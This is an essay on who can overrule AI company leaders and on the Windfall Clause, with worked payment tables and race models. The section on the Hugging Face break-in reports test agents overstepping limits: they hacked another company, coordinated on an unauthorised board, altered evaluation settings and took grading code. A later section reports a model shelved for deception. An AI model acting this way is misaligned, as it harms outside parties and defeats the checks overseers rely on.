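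OpenAI justified the change by arguing that ordinary shares would help it raise money and keep its staff. Its *Built to benefit everyone* also presents the new structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, negotiated with OpenAI for almost a year before allowing the restructuring.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes. That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to the New York Times, as cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about 3 cents for every $100 it held in shares.

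The foundation's current stake in OpenAI is less clear. An anonymous website, *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), lists it as 25.8% in April 2026, after investors had put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That figure looks high. If all the money bought new shares, those investors got about 14% of the company, and a 26% stake should have shrunk to about 22% unless the foundation received more shares. A public prospectus would show the actual stake, but OpenAI submitted its draft confidentially, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

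### Who can overrule OpenAI's chief executive

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the restructured company, whatever the size of its stake, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman reportedly took no shares in the company, so he has no votes of his own to use to keep his job.

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the foundation also has a say over individual models. An internal group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Because the attorney general is a party to the agreement, someone outside OpenAI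 can object if the company ignores it.

Most of the people who hold these powers also sit on the company's board. When OpenAI restructured, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also directors of the for-profit company. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that leaders of other charities think it blurs the line between philanthropy and corporate power. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors would find it hard not to be dazzled by the potential profits. She still preferred the settlement to earlier plans, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants.

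Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was at first the only foundation director without a vote on the company's board. OpenAI promised to add a second such director within a year. In September 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore vote on the foundation's board and the safety committee, but can only take part in discussion at the company's board meetings.

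Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on a path that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Appointing a critic is better evidence of good faith than appointing a friend, but Christiano can't stop anything without the votes of other board members.

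OpenAI's board has tried to overrule Altman once, when it dismissed him on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and investors pressed for his return. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Fortune cites reports that safety was part of the reason for his dismissal, but an independent review found instead that trust between Altman and the board had broken down.

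Whichever account is right, the directors had every legal power they needed and still lost. An AI company's value lies largely in staff who can quickly leave for a competitor, so a board that angers them may lose much of what makes the company valuable. The agreement with California strengthens the foundation's legal position but doesn't reduce this risk. A veto over one model might be easier to defend than a dismissal, though, because employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the firing of a popular boss.

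### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders worried that the law on public benefit corporations was too weak. It lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answer to the public, as Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The founders created a trust whose members choose directors and have no financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would gain board seats in stages and receive advance notice of major corporate changes.

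The trust can now choose four of the seven directors. The founders choose the other three through their single Class F share. If the trustees thought the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves. They would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace them with people who would. Anthropic expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

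It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board. OpenAI's arrangements on this point are stronger, at least on paper.

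The trust has not always had a majority of the sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examined the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the share offering. At that time, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees could have gained a majority by filling the seat, but until they did, their directors could not outvote management on their own.

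Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The certificate that loops read had no mechanism for this, which suggests that the terms are in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. Some way to overrule the trust is reasonable, because five trustees whom nobody could remove might also make bad decisions. But outsiders can't judge how much power the trust has without knowing the terms for overruling it.

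The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg lists four trustees as of October 2026 and one empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to run the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise intended for trustees, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees.

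Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

The founders' power is conditional. If a majority of them can't agree on a vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that hostile investors couldn't replace all the directors in one election. The trust would keep its majority.

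All this protects Anthropic well against investors who want it to put profit first. It gives less protection if the founders are wrong, since they run the company, choose three directors and may be able to change the trust with the employees' help. The trust hasn't publicly faced a test like OpenAI's in 2023.

### Founders in charge at Google, Meta and SpaceX

In practice, nobody can overrule Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, because he is chief executive and holds super-voting shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives this arrangement as an example of a wider pattern in technology companies. Elon Musk is in the same position at SpaceX, so he also has the last word on its AI division, the former xAI.

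Google DeepMind has more layers of oversight, since its managers answer to Alphabet's, who answer to a board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares and so have great influence over who sits on that board. Neither runs the company day to day, so Alphabet's chief executive, unlike Zuckerberg or Musk, has somebody above him who could plausibly dismiss him.

A founder with permanent control can act for the public good without anyone's approval. Mark Zuckerberg could cancel a dangerous model or release it, whatever Meta's other shareholders wanted. The outcome depends on one person's judgement, and no one has the job of checking it.

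### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, even though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. Some 700 took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

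In a later disclosure, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents used other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers. It said the agents changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

No internal or external check stopped the agents before they reached another company's computers. The powers OpenAI has given its safety committee mainly concern whether to release a model, so they would have done little to prevent this harm, which happened during testing. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test but was harmed by it, which is the pattern economists would expect.

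OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and the outside checks came after it. California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has yet tested that allegation. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also disclosed that its agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU's AI law doesn't cover such cases because it exempts research. If they are right, a company has fewer legal duties while a model is still being researched, which is when it knows least about what the model can do.

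### A model that OpenAI held back

Two months after the break-in, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

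This internal check worked. A company that cared only about short-term revenue would have released the model, especially with rivals releasing new ones every few weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

It is unclear how far this case generalises. OpenAI wrote the standard and could have lowered it, and it also ran the tests and judged the result. It made the decision soon after the Hugging Face affair, when a second accident would have been very embarrassing. The delay was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The case is good evidence that a private company will give up some weeks of sales for safety, but not that it would give up a year of sales or its place at the front of the field.

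### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator that investigated the break-in. He says talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

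Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know, and the important issue is then whether the rule was sensible. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and decided the penalty. The researchers therefore had no protection inside the company if they were right, and OpenAI has no neutral finding to cite if it was right. The case matters beyond the three researchers because most internal checks depend on employees who are willing to report bad news. OpenAI's staff defeated the board in 2023 when nearly all of them acted together, but three employees acting alone don't have that power.

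### Evaluators inside the companies

Six days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

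OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A month after dismissing Korbak, the company had therefore made a formal agreement with the evaluator at the centre of his complaint. This could be a correction, or a sign that OpenAI really had objected to the channel of contact rather than the contact itself.

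These agreements were the most useful step either company took toward outside oversight in 2026. Aprill complains that OpenAI has to publish so little that outsiders find it hard to know how well it is governed. An evaluator who can look at internal work may notice a problem long before a court or a newspaper does.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, though. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their regulator can order it to change its practices or even close it. METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. It can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run, and it has to consider that Anthropic might not invite it back after a harsh report. As an outside reviewer, METR can inform the public, but Anthropic still makes the decisions.

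In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The situation may have changed, or the two statements may have used different measures. Either way, people outside the company had to rely on its own account of how much AI was speeding up its progress, which is one of the most important facts about AI development.

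### Slowing down together

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its safety policy, dropping its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports, outside expert review in some cases, and goals that the company itself calls nonbinding. The commentary presents this as the last step in a gradual loosening. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, had already cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the second version in October 2024, and to 1.7 a year later.

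As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic will let evaluators in even if other companies don't, but thinks slowing down makes sense only if the whole industry does it. This is a reasonable argument about competition, but the same reasoning would lead any single company to skip a costly test. Anthropic's position also shows how little a voluntary promise binds the company that made it. Anthropic needed no government's permission to drop its promise to pause, and it did so the same month it raised $30 billion from investors.

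On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

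Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the N words that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity for each company's models until the company has shown its safeguards.

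Anthropic answered within days. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he objected to the measure, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He said it would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company could keep its model's text prediction just above the floor and go on making it better at hacking or chemistry.

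Kaplan's objection to this particular measure is strong, but it doesn't rule out measuring in other ways. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had estimated. Rules that rely on outside estimates of computing power would have misjudged those models, which makes access for evaluators more important to any agreement.

The exchange went further than most public statements by rival companies, since one side proposed a limit on its own product and the other replied with data. But it created no obligations, and an agreement between the two would leave out Google, Meta and SpaceX. On November 12, a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, tried to bind all five companies by asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites the company leaders'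 own warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which legislators didn't write with superintelligence in mind. A voluntary limit would avoid that legal difficulty, but a company that respected it could lose customers to one that secretly exceeded it, and neither Altman and Brockman's proposal nor Kaplan's reply gives anyone the power to stop the second company.

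## How the Windfall Clause works

A Windfall Clause would be a contract in which a company, the signatory, promises to give away part of any windfall profits. The body that receives the money, the distributor, could sue if the company didn't pay. Anthropic's promise to pause, by contrast, was voluntary, and the company could drop it.

### From a book to a draft contract

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that AI companies could agree in advance to share any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, evenly among all people. Shareholders would keep everything below it. He thought the promise would cost companies almost nothing, since each was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling. He also thought governments might later turn the promise into law.

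Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but didn't pursue it for some time because they weren't sure company law allowed it. Cullen O'Keefe looked into the question as an intern there in the summer of 2018 and decided it wasn't a particularly hard case, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). O'Keefe and colleagues published the full proposal in January 2020. By then O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which also helped fund the report.

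The Windfall Clause is designed for an unlikely future in which a few AI companies earn larger profits than any company ever has, perhaps while AI takes over most paid work. The payments would then act as insurance for people who can no longer find work, including those in countries with no AI companies to tax.

### What a signatory would owe

The payment depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets only as an illustration:

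| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on the profit within the bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the money inside its bracket. In the report's main example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The rates change at $268 billion and at $2.68 trillion, so the company owes:

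- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit.

More generally, let p be the profit and w the payment, both as percentages of gross world product. Then

w = 0, if p is at most 0.1

w = 0.01 × (p − 0.1), if p is between 0.1 and 1

w = 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1), if p is between 1 and 10

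w = 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10), if p is above 10

A company whose profit equals 2% of gross world product gives away about 10% of that profit, and one whose profit equals 10% gives away about 18%. The top rate would probably never apply, because even with a generous profit margin of 20%, a company would need about half of all the revenue in the world to reach it.

The brackets are tied to world output, so the thresholds rise if AI makes the whole economy much larger. Payments increase gradually, so a company always keeps more when it earns more and never gains by holding its profit just below a threshold. The 1% bracket roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It lets the distributor learn to handle the money while the sums are small, and a company that has been paying for years will find it hard to convince a court that it never meant the promise seriously.

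### What AI companies would owe today

Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made a profit of about 0.06% of gross world product and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above the first threshold, the Saudi state oil company Aramco.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first threshold is about $120 billion and the second is about $1.2 trillion. The table applies the brackets to rounded profits for each company's latest full financial year. The financial year of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, ends in January.

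| Company | Profit before tax | Share of gross world product | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $160 billion | 0.13% | About $400 million |
| Nvidia | About $140 billion | 0.12% | About $200 million |
| OpenAI | Loss | None | Nothing |
| Anthropic | Loss | None | Nothing |

So two companies would owe something, but not much. Alphabet would pay a quarter of 1% of its profit. Nvidia would pay $200 million, the same amount that Anthropic committed to economic policy research in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Near the threshold, payments are sensitive to the estimate of world output. Using $110 trillion instead would raise Nvidia's payment to $300 million.

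The brackets apply to a company's profits from all sources, so Alphabet would pay mostly out of its advertising business. The two companies whose leaders talk most about AGI would pay nothing. Alphabet's profit would have to grow about sevenfold before the 20% rate applied to any of it.

### Why American company law allows the promise

Shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, because directors must act in the interests of their company. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and under the "business judgment rule" its courts mostly defer to the directors' decisions. A gift must still be reasonable, and as a guide the courts use the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the only Delaware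 case on this point, the two sides valued a gift to a museum at 7% and at 15–17% of the company's net income. The court approved the gift without deciding which side was right.

A windfall payment could easily exceed 10%. The report's answer is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company makes it. Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Using a discount rate of 10% a year, the report puts the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the biggest corporate donor gave away in 2015. (The report multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion.)

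Stock options work in a similar way. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013. That amount would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth, and they were probably a reasonable reward at the time.

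I find the argument convincing for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but it weakens as the windfall gets closer.

If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in ten years, their expected cost would be about $207 billion, and a shareholder would have a much better case. The promise also becomes more expensive as the prospect of a windfall becomes clearer, so companies become less likely to sign. This is why the report calls the project time-sensitive.

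A challenge gets harder once a company has signed. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue, and later payments wouldn't restart that period. A Delaware court applied this rule when a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, rejecting the argument that the company's continuing payments were a continuing wrong. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent third party, which here would be the distributor. American courts have traditionally enforced promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return.

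Other countries' laws raise different problems. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, which examines a clause under English law, advises signatories and industry bodies not to champion the clause loudly, because doing so could breach competition law. An English signatory that followed this advice would lose much of the good publicity that is supposed to make signing worthwhile.

### Three possible distributors

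The 2020 report describes three bodies that could receive the money. One, a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would make grants to whatever improves human welfare most per dollar. Several managers from different countries would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly helped their own country. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little reason to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest giving an outside party a contractual right to sue.

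A Windfall Trust would hold the money for all living people as equal beneficiaries. It could pay them cash or invest for later generations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, has worked on a detailed design, and in late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, payments would start with the most economically vulnerable and grow into a minimum income for everyone. That income would take more than one windfall, because $488 billion shared among about 8.2 billion people comes to about $60 each. If the trust paid only the poorest tenth, each would get about $600 a year, which would change many of their lives.

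An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, with separate teams for areas such as health and infrastructure. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could sit on its oversight body. A signatory might provide AI services in place of some of the money it owed, but only if a team asked for them.

The grant-making fund would probably do the most good per dollar. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has rated malaria prevention and deworming above cash payments. But the fund would let a few experts direct perhaps half a trillion dollars a year, whereas the trust would let each person decide what they need. The AI for Good Fund has the most obvious conflict of interest, since AI companies would help govern a body meant to find uses for AI.

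### Ways to avoid paying

A common objection is that no company will ever earn enough to owe much under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this is likely and say other policies will have to deal with the cases the clause doesn't cover. Those may include a very rich AI industry with healthy competition. A company with profits equal to 9% of today's gross world product would owe about $1.9 trillion. If ten companies made 0.9% each, they would owe less than $100 billion in total, although the industry's profits would be the same and just as many people might be out of work.

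A company that reached the threshold would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. It might move profits to a subsidiary, so the clause should count the profits of the whole group. It might also pay the money to shareholders as dividends first. American law limits this by allowing dividends only from what remains after a company has accounted for its debts, which would include a binding windfall payment. *England & Wales & Windfalls* treats dividends as a real risk under English law and recommends a general duty of good faith and express bans on specific avoidance tactics.

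The company might also sell its AI business to a company that hasn't signed the clause. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion, of which the shareholders would keep $1 trillion after windfall payments. The sale price counts as profit, so the company would owe windfall payments on it too, and the shareholders would lose by accepting anything below $3 trillion. This argument applies to a sale but not to a spin-off, in which a company gives the shares of its AI business to its own shareholders and receives no payment. To cover spin-offs, the contract would have to bind the new company as well.

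A simpler way for a company to reduce its payments is to spend more, since spending lowers profit. The report suggests basing payments on the company's stock-market value instead, because managers can't push that down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

The clause would be hardest to enforce against a company that refused to pay. By the time it owed money, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, with the best lawyers and perhaps the best AI. The report proposes that the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help in court. These terms are sensible, but a company willing to defy a court could also ignore them.

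### A promise or a tax

Governments could also use windfall profits to benefit the public by taxing them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation has more democratic legitimacy and that governments might find it easier to make companies pay, and they don't want the clause to replace taxation. They value the clause for its international reach and because persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a legislature. They also argue that a company with trillions of dollars could defeat a new tax by lobbying, so it's better to bind the company before it becomes that rich. That is a good argument for acting early, but a legislature could also pass a windfall tax early.

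A company that signs the clause might have to pay twice, because a private contract can't stop a government from taxing it. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, notes that the clause counts profit before tax and that American law limits the tax deduction for gifts. If a government taxed profits at 55% and the company also owed 50% under the clause, it would owe $1.05 on each extra dollar of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing the company from some of its payments when the combined burden gets too high. An independent body could decide when a tax is good enough to replace the clause. They think a fair worldwide tax would qualify, but a badly designed national one would not.

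Either method can discourage investment. A project that returns 20% before tax returns 15% after a 25% tax. If the clause takes another 20% of the pre-tax profit, the return falls to 11%, and in the top bracket it falls to 5%, which is too low for most risky projects. The effect on a company's decisions today should be small because windfall profits are unlikely, but it would grow just as the company became most important to the world economy.

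Some AI executives are now discussing taxes too. In an essay reported by Fortune, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that taxes on "relevant companies", or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. His suggestion doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, but the company could commit itself by signing a Windfall Clause, without waiting for Congress.

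### Who would control the money

Larks also argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that makes $1 trillion in profit, and the clause takes half. The executive's share of the profit falls from $100 billion to $50 billion, but the executive may also get to direct $500 billion of charitable spending. The executive can't spend that money on personal luxuries but can use it to support political causes, which is what many very rich people want money for. Winning the race to AGI would then be worth more to the executive, and losing it to a political opponent would be worse.

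A commenter on the essay objected that all three of the report's distributors are separate from the company. Larks replied that the criticism was aimed at what real attempts would probably look like, and that a chief executive would have great influence over how the company set up its distributor. OpenAI's history supports this, since most of its foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Larks doubts that board supervision would help much, because many technology founders have boards full of friends.

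The essay's remedy is for companies to name the beneficiaries in advance, ideally all the same ones. Its options include the American government, the UN and equal cash payments to everyone alive. Equal payments would answer the objection best, because nobody would choose who gets the money. The objection is therefore strong against a vague promise to benefit humanity but much weaker against a contract that names the Windfall Trust.

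### Whether a clause would make an AI race safer

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use a mathematical model to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They start from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model of an AI race. Each company has a capability c, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is s, the chance of a disaster that leaves every company with nothing is 1 − s.

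A company values winning without a disaster at 1, and a rival winning without a disaster at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0, companies don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is greater than the runner-up's by an amount D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D, which makes winning worth about s − D. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore stays behind only if

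s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ D / e

If D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader can't raise its safety above 0.4 without losing its lead, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Under a Windfall Clause, the winner gives away a fraction t of the prize. Let d measure how much the companies dislike the donation, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Losing now hurts less, because part of the prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Enmity falls from e to

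e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d)

If d is 0.2 and the companies pledge half of the prize, enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. A pledge of about 65% removes the danger completely and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.87, because a smaller prize it is certain to receive is worth more than a larger one that a disaster would probably destroy.

Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing, and that they gain most when the race is most dangerous, such as when there are more competitors or their abilities are closer. If two typical companies sign before they know who is ahead, they must pledge the whole windfall to reach full safety, and they still gain as long as d is at most about 0.4. If they sign after they know, a partial pledge can be enough, and both can gain whenever d is at most 0.5, or at higher values if the race is unsafe. A leader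 gains nothing by signing if it is so far ahead that it can already be fully safe and still win.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that every competitor has to sign before the clause takes effect and that each trusts the others to pay. They also depend on there being a single winner, no company being able to earn a windfall without risking disaster, and a disaster hurting all of them equally. A real race includes companies in rival countries, and if any company refused to sign, the clause would not take effect.

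The pledges are also much larger than those in the 2020 report, whose brackets take about 10% of a profit worth 2% of gross world product. In the formula, a 10% pledge raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to about 0.44. The model also assumes that winners and losers feel the same about the donation. If the winner's chief executive controls the money, as Larks fears, the winner loses little by giving it away, and the losers may resent the donation as much as the victory. If they do, enmity stays at e and the race is as dangerous as before. So a clause could make companies safer, but only if it is large, everyone signs it, and the money goes somewhere that rivals can accept.

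### No known signatory

No major AI company had committed to a Windfall Clause by the start of 2025. AABoyles (2020) had posed the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*. The 121 forecasters' final estimate was a 1% chance, and the question resolved as "No". On a related question, forecasters gave a 1% chance that a clause would have taken effect five years after AGI. No company is known to have signed one since. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest equivalent, but OpenAI removed it in 2025.

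O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to have reasons to sign. A signatory would get goodwill at once and pay only much later, if ever. Hiring might become easier, and governments might be less inclined to seize or heavily tax its profits. A mining company in the Belgian Congo made a similar offer in 1946, partly to avoid nationalisation. It had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb, and it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

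These reasons have not been enough so far. Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, so a clause that attracts the idealists among them would also cost them part of their own windfall. Signing has also become more expensive because investors now take the possibility of enormous AI profits seriously. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 acquired a claim on its future profits, and signing a clause now would give away part of that claim.

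## How windfall payments could become shares

A Windfall Clause would normally require a company to pay cash, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could pay in shares instead. In a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe said that a clause based on shares might be better. Shares would give whoever distributes the windfall a lasting claim on the company's profits, and possibly a vote.

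An AI company's shares could reach the public in four ways. Once the signatory becomes rich enough, it could issue new shares to the distributor. It could instead give the distributor a bond years in advance, which would turn into shares if the windfall comes. The distributor could take its payments in cash and buy shares with them. Or a public fund could buy shares without waiting for a windfall.

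### New shares at a threshold

Larch, the imaginary AI company with 1 billion shares, might first have to amend its charter to create a class of shares for the distributor. The contract would then set a threshold, such as a market value of $5 trillion, and a stake, such as 5%. When Larch reached the threshold, it would issue about 52.6 million new shares to the distributor at no charge. These shares would be worth $250 billion. Larch would pay no cash, and the existing shareholders would bear the full cost because they would own a smaller percentage of the company.

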